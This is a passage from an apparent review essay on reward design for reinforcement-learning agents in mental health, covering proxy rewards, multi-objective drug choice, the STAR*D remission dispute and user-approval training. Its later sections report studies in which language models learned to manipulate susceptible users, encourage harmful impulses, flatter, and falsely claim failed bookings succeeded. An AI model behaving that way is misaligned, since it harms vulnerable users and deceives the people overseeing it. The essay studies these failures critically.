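Attendance is a reasonable short-term reward for an agent that sends appointment reminders, since most therapies can't help people who don't turn up. Over the long term, it rewards the agent for keeping people in therapy indefinitely. Another possible reward is the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, but this may partly be because people who are already improving think better of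 their therapist. A chatbot could also earn high alliance ratings by agreeing with everything the patient says and dropping the difficult exercises.

### When people stop opening the app

App use is a tempting reward because the phone records it within minutes and nobody has to answer a question. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* why they chose it for LowSalt4Life 2 (LS4L2), a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When the phone detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the program decides whether to send a notification. In one group, it sends notifications at random with 80% probability for two months, and then a contextual bandit decides. The bandit's reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

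The team wanted participants to choose low-salt food, but a phone can't detect that. Laboratory tests of salt intake couldn't measure the effect of a single notification. The team also rejected surveys, because they burden participants, often go unanswered and may be inaccurate. Opening the app seemed a suitable substitute because people can use it to look up low-salt options on the spot.

Gonzalez and colleagues also explain when this substitute stops working. At first, few participants think about salt as they enter a shop, so someone who opens the app is probably doing what the trial intends. By the final month, a participant who has formed the habit may pick the low-salt soup without looking at their phone. The agent receives a reward of 0 because the participant didn't open the app, so it may send fewer notifications than the team would like. The team accepted this because people also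 tire of notifications, and plans to examine whether the reward was suitable after the trial.

The mistake is fairly harmless in LS4L2, since someone who has learned to avoid salt loses little when the reminders stop. It could be serious in an app for depression, where people may stop opening the app because they have recovered or because they are too depressed to pick up the phone. If notifications don't change how often either group opens the app, a bandit will learn to stop notifying both groups.

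Rewarding app use can also favour the less effective of two programmes. Suppose people who have recovered open an app on 5% of days and everyone else opens it on 40%. If a programme helps 60 of its 100 users recover, its users open the app on 19% of days on average. If it helps only 30 recover, the average is 29.5%.

Using an app more may also help people recover, because they may learn more from it. A correlation between use and recovery can't show whether it does, since motivated people may be more likely both to use an app and to recover. To find out, researchers would have to randomise something that increases use, then measure symptoms. For example, Deng and colleagues estimated higher engagement for the alcohol app Drink Less, but their estimate doesn't show that anyone would have drunk less.

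### The best drug for every set of priorities

Even an accurate symptom score leaves out things that matter to patients. For example, many antipsychotic drugs cause weight gain, and one that controls psychosis well may cause a lot of it. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) used data from the schizophrenia trial CATIE to compute the best treatment for every possible balance between outcomes, instead of picking a single reward.

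They scored patients on symptoms, on body mass index (BMI, which is weight relative to height) and on a quality-of-life scale that covers relationships, work and daily activities. They converted each result to a percentile, with higher numbers always better. For symptoms and BMI alone, the reward is

$$r_\delta=(1-\delta)\,r_{\text{symptoms}}+\delta\,r_{\text{BMI}},$$

where $\delta$ is the importance of BMI, from 0 to 1. Analysts usually fix $\delta$ and look for the best drug. Lizotte and colleagues worked in the other direction and found, for each drug, the values of $\delta$ that make it the best choice.

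At the last stage of treatment, each drug's value is a straight line in $\delta$. Suppose one drug scores 60 on symptoms and 30 on BMI, and another scores 45 and 65. The lines cross where

$$60-30\delta=45+20\delta,$$

which gives $\delta=0.3$. The drug that is better for symptoms is the right choice for anyone who gives BMI less than 30% of the importance. At earlier stages, a drug's value also depends on the best follow-up for the same $\delta$. The line then bends wherever the best follow-up changes, and the algorithm keeps track of every bend.

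| Decision in CATIE | Only symptoms count | Both count | Only BMI counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Depends on the balance | Ziprasidone |
| Next drug, if the first didn't control symptoms | Clozapine | Clozapine, unless BMI counts heavily | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (grouped together because there were few patients) |
| Next drug, if the first had intolerable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone for milder symptoms | Often risperidone | Ziprasidone |

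Adding quality of life to symptoms and BMI often changed little. For patients who had stopped a drug because of side effects, the choice of the next drug usually depended on the importance of BMI, not on the relative importance of symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that this is because the latter two are closely related. For the first drug, however, ziprasidone was best over a wider range of priorities when symptoms counted for less.

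A patient and a psychiatrist can use such results to see whether the patient's priorities are close to a boundary, where a slight change would alter the recommendation. But the analysis didn't correct for missing data or estimate how uncertain the boundaries were. Half of CATIE's participants left early, and filling in missing data had already overturned a drug recommendation in STAR\*D, so the boundaries may well be in the wrong place.

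The meaning of $\delta$ also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling the BMI scores in the two-drug example would move the point where the lines cross from 0.3 to 0.18. A patient with $\delta=0.25$ would then get the other drug, although neither the drugs nor the patient had changed. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the BMI reward by 50 in one analysis, the ranges of $\delta$ for two of the three drugs shrank to almost nothing.

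### Recommending more than one treatment

A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) gives an example with four treatments and two outcomes, both scored so that higher is better.

| Treatment | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.6 |

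With equal weights, A and B each score 5 and C scores 4.9. Any other weights put either A or B further ahead. The method would therefore never recommend C, although many patients might prefer a moderate result on both outcomes to a very bad result on one.

A different rule, Pareto optimality, discards a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. It keeps A, B and C but discards D. Lizotte and Laber argue that even this rule may be too strict, because D is nearly as good as C and might suit someone who is allergic to C. They propose a looser rule that can keep treatments with similar results.

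*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) introduced the idea of recommending a set of treatments when outcomes conflict. Its method handled a choice between two treatments at no more than two decision points, and Lizotte and Laber later extended it to any number of treatments and decision points. The calculation becomes harder with more stages because the value of a first drug depends on which follow-up the patient later picks from the set. The newer method therefore has to consider every follow-up that someone might reasonably want. This also allows for patients who change their minds. Someone who gained 10 kg on the first drug may care more about weight gain when choosing the second, whereas the method of weighted sums assumes that the relative importance of each outcome stays the same throughout.

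Someone still has to choose from the set. In a clinic, a patient and a psychiatrist can do this by discussing two or three drugs, but an agent that has to send a message every morning without supervision has no one to make the choice.

Sometimes people can rank outcomes but can't say how much of one they would trade for another. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (Duke, Laber and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation. Ranking also requires care, because under a strict ranking with symptoms first, a drug that lowers symptoms trivially more than another ranks above it, even if the other drug avoids 10 kg of weight gain.

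### Who should set the weights

Designers can ask experts to combine the outcomes into a single score for all patients. *Estimation and optimization of composite outcomes*, a statistics paper, argues that this approach ignores differences in what patients value and that experts sometimes can't produce a good score. Asking each patient exactly how much weight to give each outcome is slow, and the answers may be unreliable.

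For drugs, patients should probably decide, with a clinician's help, after seeing what each option would mean for them. They will live with both the symptoms and the side effects. A texting agent can't hold that conversation every day, so its designers in effect set the weights for everyone when they write the reward. They should at least publish the weights and ask people with the condition to review them beforehand.

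Patients' own priorities can't always determine the reward, because an illness may alter them. Lizotte and colleagues treat a lower BMI as better, which is sensible for most people on antipsychotics. In anorexia, however, the wish to weigh less is part of the illness, and an agent that put that wish first would make the patient worse. During mania, someone may see no value in treating a mood that feels wonderful. One answer is to use the priorities the person stated while well, within limits a clinician sets.

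### How the measure changed STAR\*D's results

STAR\*D's best-known result is that about 67% of patients would reach remission after up to four treatments. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the trial's data in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates* and put the rate at 35.0%.

The trial's protocol defined remission as a score below 8 on the Hamilton depression scale, which interviewers administered by phone without knowing the patient's treatment. The original summary instead used the QIDS, which patients filled out themselves at clinic visits. Pigott and colleagues went back to the Hamilton scale and excluded 931 people who had no qualifying Hamilton score at the start, including 99 whose scores were already low enough to count as remission.

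| Cumulative remission | Measure | People who left before remission |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | QIDS | Assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed |
| 41.3% | Hamilton scale, or QIDS if the final Hamilton score is missing | Counts them as not in remission |
| 35.0% | Hamilton scale only | Counts them as not in remission |

The original investigators replied in *The STAR\*D Data Remain Strong* (Rush, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) that a journal editor had requested the summary as an additional analysis, so the protocol's choice of measure didn't apply to it. Staff administered the Hamilton scale only at the start and end of each treatment level, so people who dropped out usually had no final score, whereas the QIDS was available from every visit. The investigators also objected that the reanalysis used rules made afterwards to remove 941 patient records, including those of many people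 who had improved a great deal.

In Psychiatric Times' *Rejecting the Accusation of a Violated STAR\*D Protocol*, the investigators identify the assumption about dropouts as the largest source of disagreement. The figures support them, since adding the QIDS results for people without a final Hamilton score accounts for only about 6 of the 32 percentage points between the two rates. The other 26 come mainly from different assumptions about dropouts and different rules about whom to include.

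The investigators also raise a weaker objection. Rush and colleagues call the 35% figure implausible because 28% of patients had already reached remission on the Hamilton scale at level one, which would leave only 7% for all the later treatments. But later treatments added little to the total because so few patients stayed to try them. In the reanalysis, only 1,134 of 3,110 patients started a second treatment, and about 21% of them reached remission, which adds just 8 percentage points to the overall rate.

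The 35% figure is the share of people starting treatment who had a recorded remission. The true share is likely higher, because some of the others probably recovered after leaving. The 67% figure is optimistic if people left because treatment was failing. An agent choosing between two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind of rate it used. Suppose 40% of patients abandon one drug and half of the rest reach remission, while 10% abandon the other and 40% of the rest reach remission. The first drug then has the higher remission rate among people who stay (50% versus 40%), but the second has the higher rate among everyone who starts (36% versus 30%).

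The choice of outcome also affects comparisons between STAR\*D's treatments. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from patients who added either bupropion or buspirone to citalopram. The original investigators had reported a larger fall in QIDS scores with bupropion. On the Hamilton scale, remission rates were almost equal, at 25.0% with bupropion and 25.8% with buspirone. But among people who had not been suicidal when they started the second drug, new suicidal thoughts appeared in 3.6% on bupropion (6 of 168) and 13.9% on buspirone (24 of 173). An agent rewarded only for Hamilton remissions would have little basis for preferring either drug, while one also penalised for new suicidal thoughts would choose bupropion.

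This preprint comes from the same group of critics. Xu and colleagues call the difference in suicidal thoughts unexpected and say it needs replication. They also excluded 124 patients from the original analysis, so the change of scale may not be the only reason bupropion's advantage disappeared.

### Penalties and limits

A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty for harm, as in the earlier example of a dangerous drug combination. Designers can instead forbid the agent from exceeding a set level of risk.

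Suppose an app offers an exercise about painful memories to 1,000 users, 100 of whom have recently been through a trauma. The exercise causes serious distress in 8% of those 100 people and 0.1% of the others. Its reward is 3 points of engagement, compared with 1 point for a gentle exercise that carries no risk. With a penalty of 30 points for each case of serious distress, the expected reward for offering the memory exercise to someone with recent trauma is

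$$3-0.08\times30=0.6,$$

so the agent chooses the gentle exercise for them. If a redesign makes the memory exercise more engaging and raises its reward to 4 points, the result is 1.6 and the agent chooses it, although it is just as dangerous as before.

A limit on risk doesn't depend on the size of the reward, but its effect depends on whether it applies to the average or to each person. If all 1,000 users do the memory exercise, about 8.9 will suffer serious distress, eight of them from the trauma group. The average risk is 0.89%, so a limit of 1% on the average would allow the exercise. A limit of 1% for each person would block it for the trauma group, however engaging it became, but only if the agent's data identify who belongs to that group. If nobody has recorded the trauma, every user appears to have a risk of 0.89%.

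Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent for behavioural health that uses both a penalty and a limit. The agent estimates people's emotional state from signals such as the wording of their messages or their tone of voice. Its reward combines engagement with a score for how well each action suits that emotional state, minus a penalty for safety violations. It also has to satisfy

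$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\right]\le d,$$

where $C_t$ is the emotional or ethical cost of an action and $d$ is the highest total cost allowed. The left side is an average, so the agent could meet the limit while exposing a small group to high risk, as with the memory exercise. The factor $\gamma$ also makes later harm count for less. If $\gamma=0.95$ and the agent makes one decision a day, harm on day 60 counts only about 5% as much as harm on the first day.

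The agent enforces the limit by raising a second penalty when its estimate of the total cost exceeds $d$ and lowering it when the estimate falls below $d$. This is harmless in a simulation, but in live use some people would come to harm before the penalty was high enough to prevent it. Keerthana and Gupta outline simulations to test the proposal but report no results, and they acknowledge that a formal guarantee of meeting the limit would strengthen the proposal considerably.

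Blocking actions known to be dangerous is safer than penalizing harm or limiting average harm, but no restriction can correct a poor reward. An agent that never sends a message would satisfy any limit on harmful messages. An agent rewarded for engagement would still score higher with a user who keeps coming back than with one who has recovered and deleted the app.

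## When the agent changes the person who gives the feedback

Suppose designers base the agent's reward on the person's answer to "Did today's conversation help you?" instead of on engagement. Even though the answer is honest and concerns the right thing, it can fail as a reward because the conversation may change how the person answers. After weeks of soothing chats, someone who joined a programme hoping to see their friends again may sincerely stop minding that they never do. Their ratings would then rise even though they are as isolated as before.

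Designers can correct a badly chosen proxy, such as app use, by measuring something better, for example by asking the person. But if the agent has altered the person's judgement, asking them no longer provides an independent check. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every new answer comes from the altered judgement.

### Two evenings of reassurance

Someone who often fears that they have offended a friend might write to a chatbot about it each evening. The chatbot can reassure them that the friend isn't angry, or coach them to live with the doubt. On the first evening, they would rate reassurance 7 and coaching 6. If the chatbot reassures them, they depend on it more by the second evening and would rate reassurance 8 and coaching 3. If it coaches them, their ratings stay at 7 and 6.

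Reassuring on both evenings earns 15 points, and coaching on both earns 12. A contextual bandit chooses reassurance on the first evening because it scores one point higher that evening. An agent that compares the two plans over both evenings also chooses reassurance, but by three points, because dependence raises the ratings that reassurance earns later. Planning ahead corrected the bandit's mistakes in earlier examples, but here it widens the harmful choice's lead.

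Suppose the person, by their original standards, would give only a 2 to an evening when they couldn't settle without the chatbot. Which plan is better then depends on whether their original or later standards count.

| Whose judgement scores the evenings | Reassure twice | Coach twice |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own on each evening | 7 + 8 = 15 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| The person's at the start | 7 + 2 = 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
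| The dependent person's | 8 + 8 = 16 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The person gives all of these scores honestly, so a more reliable questionnaire wouldn't solve the problem. Planning over a longer horizon would protect the person only if dependence eventually lowered their ratings. If they came to resent the dependence and rated the second evening's reassurance 4, reassuring twice would earn 11 points, and an agent that planned ahead would coach instead.

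### Rewards that depend on a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in general form. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function that scores every step. In their version, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change both the situation and the standard by which the person judges it:

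$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach. Letting the agent track $\theta$ doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which $\theta$ to use to score each step.

Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes the idea, so he rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so an agent that adds up his ratings and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The researchers prove a more general result for a simple class of problems in which the person can change only once. In these problems, an agent with a long enough horizon will change the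 person if it can then get a higher average rating than it ever could without doing so.

Agents with short horizons can also fail. An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it raises a reader's interest today, even though it erodes their trust later. Looking further ahead may lead the agent to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have when people change, and find a fault in each.

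| What the agent aims for | Main fault |
|---|---|
| High ratings at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| A good verdict from the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| What the person wanted at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| What they would have come to want without the agent | It gives up on helping them change for the better |
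| High ratings, with the person changing exactly as they would have without the agent | Often little is allowed except doing nothing |
| A high rating for the next step only | Clickbait still works, and the agent is less capable |
| What one chosen version of the person wants | Someone has to choose the version |
| A result that no version of the person ranks below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

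An example with a therapy chatbot shows the problem with using a person's starting preferences. A user called Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the time the developers learn his preferences, so the chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later. A depressed person's starting judgement may itself be a symptom.

The examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the designers know exactly how each version of the person would judge every action. A real designer would also have to estimate these judgments, which would make the choice harder.

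### Which influence is acceptable

Therapy is partly meant to change people's judgements. Someone who thinks "I fail at everything" may learn to judge themselves less harshly, and if they then rate their days higher, the treatment has worked. So an agent can change how people rate their lives without wronging them. Researchers have proposed several tests for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence.

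One way to judge an agent's influence is by the means it uses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, such as explaining how exercise helps the heart, from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. But legitimate therapy doesn't always work through argument; exposure therapy, for example, reduces fear through experience. And a chatbot could make the anxious person dependent on it even if it told them only true and relevant facts about their friend every evening.

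Another test is whether people endorse the result. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses whether users reach conclusions that they would accept as their own on reflection, which follow-up surveys could check. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how much a person, looking back at the end, would prefer another course that was readily available. The dependent person in the example would easily pass this test, since they score reassurance at 16 and coaching at 6. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the further difficulty that an AI system might change users' views on what counts as manipulation, so that they accept covert influence as fair persuasion.

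Kanwal and Tran also propose a test of inner coherence. People have short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and deeper values, and a system should not set these against one another beyond a fixed limit over time. But an agent could reduce the conflict in a harmful way. If a lonely person wants friends but dreads meeting people, the agent could resolve the conflict by persuading them that they never needed friends. That person might then pass the tests of both coherence and endorsement. Kanwal and Tran would add safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, which might catch this case, but someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation or a false belief.

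The last objective in the table is the strictest, because it requires every version of the person to find the agent at least as good as having no agent. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often lead the agent to do nothing. In mental health care, it could also let the most unwell version of a patient veto treatment.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward is users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation positively or negatively. The researchers trained Llama to produce more of what these users liked and less of what they disliked, then collected new conversations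 and repeated the process.

In the therapy-like setting, simulated users described problems such as being tempted to use drugs, steal or become violent. The researchers generated 76,800 opening situations, and each conversation ended after a single reply. When all users rewarded support for their impulses, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage those impulses, and sometimes advised users on how to act on them.

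The team then made only some of the users susceptible. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist, whereas the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the rest appropriately. The result held when the descriptions of susceptible users didn't mention gullibility. A small minority is enough because the model can distinguish these users from the rest, so it can please them without losing anyone else's approval.

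Standard tests for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with people to please them, didn't reveal the problem. The trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests and on a test for toxic language when 2% of users were susceptible. When the researchers had models write out their reasoning, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

In the therapy-like experiment, the model exploited simulated users' judgement but didn't change it, because each user had a fixed weakness and received only one reply. Another setting in the same study came closer to showing such a change. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. They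 also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't clearly increase.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed up this two-year-old experiment in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, which asks what happens when the model's input doesn't show which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model from 2024, on simulated users, between 0% and 50% of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute and readers vote on the answer.

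Before training, the model excused about 34% of the people whom readers had found at fault. That share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers among the training users. The model still distinguished people at fault from people not at fault about as well as before, but it excused more people in both groups. In the runs with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, the share excused rose almost as much among people at fault who asked for an honest answer (11 points) as among those who made no request (13 points).

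A minority of users can change how a model treats everyone. Suppose a validation-seeker's rating drops by 1 point when the model says they were at fault, and anyone else's drops by 0.2 when it wrongly excuses them. A model that can't tell users apart then gets higher ratings on average by excusing everyone once more than one user in six seeks validation. When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what users wanted, it mostly targeted those who wanted validation, as in the earlier study, and excused at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

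These experiments show what such training can do to small models, but the effect in current chatbots may be much larger or smaller. Researchers have tested newer models for manipulation without training them on user feedback. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that rates of manipulation in frontier models varied widely with the prompt, and that a model's rank on one task didn't carry over to others. A developer of a therapy chatbot therefore couldn't rely much on a good result in a negotiation game.

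### Approval from real users

Real users' approval has similar weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained two versions of its chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in 1,000. Hearts had a modest weight in one version's training and a larger weight in the other's. Meta randomly assigned users to one of these versions or the ordinary one, and each of the three answered at least a million prompts.

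The modest weight increased heart reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary chatbot. Because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat, the version with the larger weight also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. That is worrying when someone has just said that they feel miserable. The random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but not whether users felt better or whether their judgement had changed.

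The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also says the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that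 of the other changes, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. Small trials with users looked positive, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the users' response. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

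In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with the person in the two-evening example, whose satisfaction rises as they become dependent.

### Chatbots and people at risk

None of this shows how often chatbots harm people with delusions, suicidal thoughts or a tendency to become dependent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers and a background review, describes one study in which companion chatbots often failed to recognise or respond properly to signs of a crisis. Another analysis found that general chatbots used as therapists frequently missed signs of suicidal thoughts and occasionally gave insensitive or harmful answers.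 Both findings concern what the chatbots wrote, and don't show whether anyone was harmed as a result or whether training on approval was to blame.

Controlled trials could answer the question about harm, but few have monitored for it. According to a collection from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a systematic review found only two trials that explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to do so. In the same collection, Nicholas Jacobson describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which his team had staff monitor the conversations and log inappropriate replies. Good trials would also need to measure how the conversations affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

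Companies' statistics cover many users but are hard to interpret. Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health chatbot Woebot, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that it engaged with more than 1.5 million people and that the company detected no serious adverse events. If each person used Woebot for a month, and the suicide rate was 1 in 10,000 a year, about 12 people would be expected to die by suicide while using it even if the chatbot did no harm. The company learned of problems from users' own reports, surveys and reviews of worrying messages, none of which would reliably reveal a death. Its record is therefore weak evidence of safety, although Woebot had more safeguards than many chatbots, including repeated reminders that it was a robot and not a crisis service.

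Case reports have the opposite weakness, because they describe harm in detail but have no comparison group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. If 1 in 10,000 people develop psychosis each year for unrelated reasons, that would include 50,000 of those users, and many would have discussed their delusions with the chatbot. Some striking cases would appear even if the chatbot had no effect. If it instead raised the risk by a tenth, 5,000 more users a year would become ill, and no collection of case reports could reveal the increase. A randomised comparison would need to follow about 33 million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

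A person's mental health can also affect how much they use a chatbot. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot through the night. Lonely people may use a chatbot heavily and become lonelier as a result. A long record of conversations can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, which is a serious failure whatever the cause. But it can't show how the illness would have developed if the person had talked to nobody.

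### Many users or one patient

Unlike an agent that learns from one patient, a chatbot trained on approval learns from many users. Developers pool these users' reactions, train the chatbot, release it and collect reactions again. If a reply makes one user dependent, that user's later ratings are a tiny fraction of the data. When training credits each rating to a single reply, as in the work by Han and colleagues, it can favour replies that create dependence even though it doesn't account for dependence.

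An agent that learns from one patient talks to the same person every day, so any change it causes in their judgement affects its later rewards. If it also plans ahead, it can learn to change their judgement to increase those rewards. Williams and colleagues expect that adapting a separate model to each user would worsen the effects they found.

Such an agent has much less data, which offers some protection against subtle manipulation but little against crude kinds. Suppose the person's same-day rating averages one point higher after reassurance than after coaching, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points for each. After three trials of each, the agent would rank reassurance first about 80% of the time. The benefits of coaching might appear only weeks later, and the agent would need far more data to detect them.

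Both cases involve the same incentive to please and the same danger that averages will hide harm to a few people. An agent that pools data across patients may also start each new patient on reassurance because earlier patients rated it highly. A chatbot with a memory can treat each user differently even though its developers trained it on data from all users. The two cases differ more in how severe the harm can be. A texting agent that chooses between six prewritten tips can send too many soothing ones, but it can't compose a message that encourages someone to take drugs.

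### What developers have tried

Several groups have measured whether changes to training reduce these problems.

| Countermeasure | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data | Williams and colleagues | Little effect on harmful replies in the therapy-like setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data |
| Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data | Williams and colleagues | Often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best |
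| Giving hearts a smaller weight | Han and colleagues | 9.7% more hearts instead of 28%; helpfulness fell by 4% instead of 16% |
| Training without validation-seeking users | Zhang and colleagues | The model excused 34–36% of people at fault, about the same as before training |
| Penalising excuses for users who wanted to reflect | Zhang and colleagues | Fewer excuses in some runs and more in others |

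Some of the remedies made the problem harder to see. Adding safe examples improved the model's scores on safety tests, but the model still gave harmful advice. In a ticket-booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but Williams and colleagues found that it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Even with the smaller weight on hearts, 2.0% of replies contained "bye", compared with 0.7% in the ordinary version.

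Removing validation-seekers from training worked best, but this is easier with simulated users than with real ones, who rarely say what they want. A developer who could identify validation-seekers could give their ratings less weight, but that would also reduce the influence of people who seek reassurance because they are ill. The chatbot should account for these people's needs even when it doesn't give them the reassurance they want.

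Another option is to keep approval out of the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat model, reports that predicted thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. The developers stopped using these predictions directly as a reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This weakens the pressure to please users but does not remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a correction to the reward that is optimal under idealised conditions, but its analysis of the correction is theoretical.

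After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, take expert testers' doubts more seriously and block releases over problems with the model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. These changes add a check that doesn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI's account gave no measured results for them.

A mental health programme could also check its agent's effect by asking a clinician who hasn't seen its messages to assess the patient, or by pausing the agent for a week at random times and asking how the patient is managing. In the two-evening example, a pause would reveal the dependence that didn't show in the ratings. It might also distress someone who had come to rely on the chatbot, so a clinician would need to be available. The programme should keep these checks out of the reward, because an agent rewarded for a clinician's good opinion could learn to coach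 patients on what to tell the clinician.

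## Whether mental health differs from other kinds of care

Doctors in every specialty deal with late results, gaps in records and patients who respond differently to the same treatment. Someone could therefore object that the difficulties described so far are common to all of medicine, and that reinforcement learning has helped patients anyway. The best evidence for this objection is three randomised trials in diabetes and chronic pain, each of which ran a live agent for months. How well they support it depends on what the researchers compared the agent with, and on whether the agent improved people's health or only the behaviour it was rewarded for.

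### Text messages that encourage walking

The DIAMANTE trial is the closest of the three to mental health care, because everyone in it had both diabetes and symptoms of depression. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) analysed 168 people recruited from San Francisco's public clinics and through online adverts, fewer than the 276 planned. For 24 weeks, the control group received only a weekly question about mood. Another group also received up to two texts a day, chosen at random, with feedback on their step count and encouragement to walk. For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit chose the kinds of text and the time of day. Its reward was the number of steps the person's phone counted over the next day.

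Daily steps rose by 606 in the adaptive group over the programme, compared with 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group. An extra 606 steps is about six minutes of walking. The adaptive group's trend was significantly steeper than the other two, but the three trends did not differ significantly among people recruited online.

The adaptive group also started lowest. On the fitted trend lines, it went from 3,197 steps a day to 3,803, while the group that got random texts went from 3,698 to 3,757 and the control group from 3,480 to 3,616. The adaptive group finished fewer than 50 steps ahead of the random group. If its members had always walked less than the others, the agent may have caused the whole rise. If they joined during an unusually inactive spell, some of the rise would have happened anyway. They averaged only 2,277 steps on the first day, far below their own trend line,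 but one day's data is only slight evidence for the second explanation.

The statistical model also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it lets each person start at a different level but assumes that everyone in a group shares the same trend. If individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps per day, gaining or losing 1,700 steps over the programme would be ordinary. The standard error of the difference between the adaptive and random groups would then be about 1.9 steps per day instead of the published 0.85, and the difference of 3.3 would no longer be significant.

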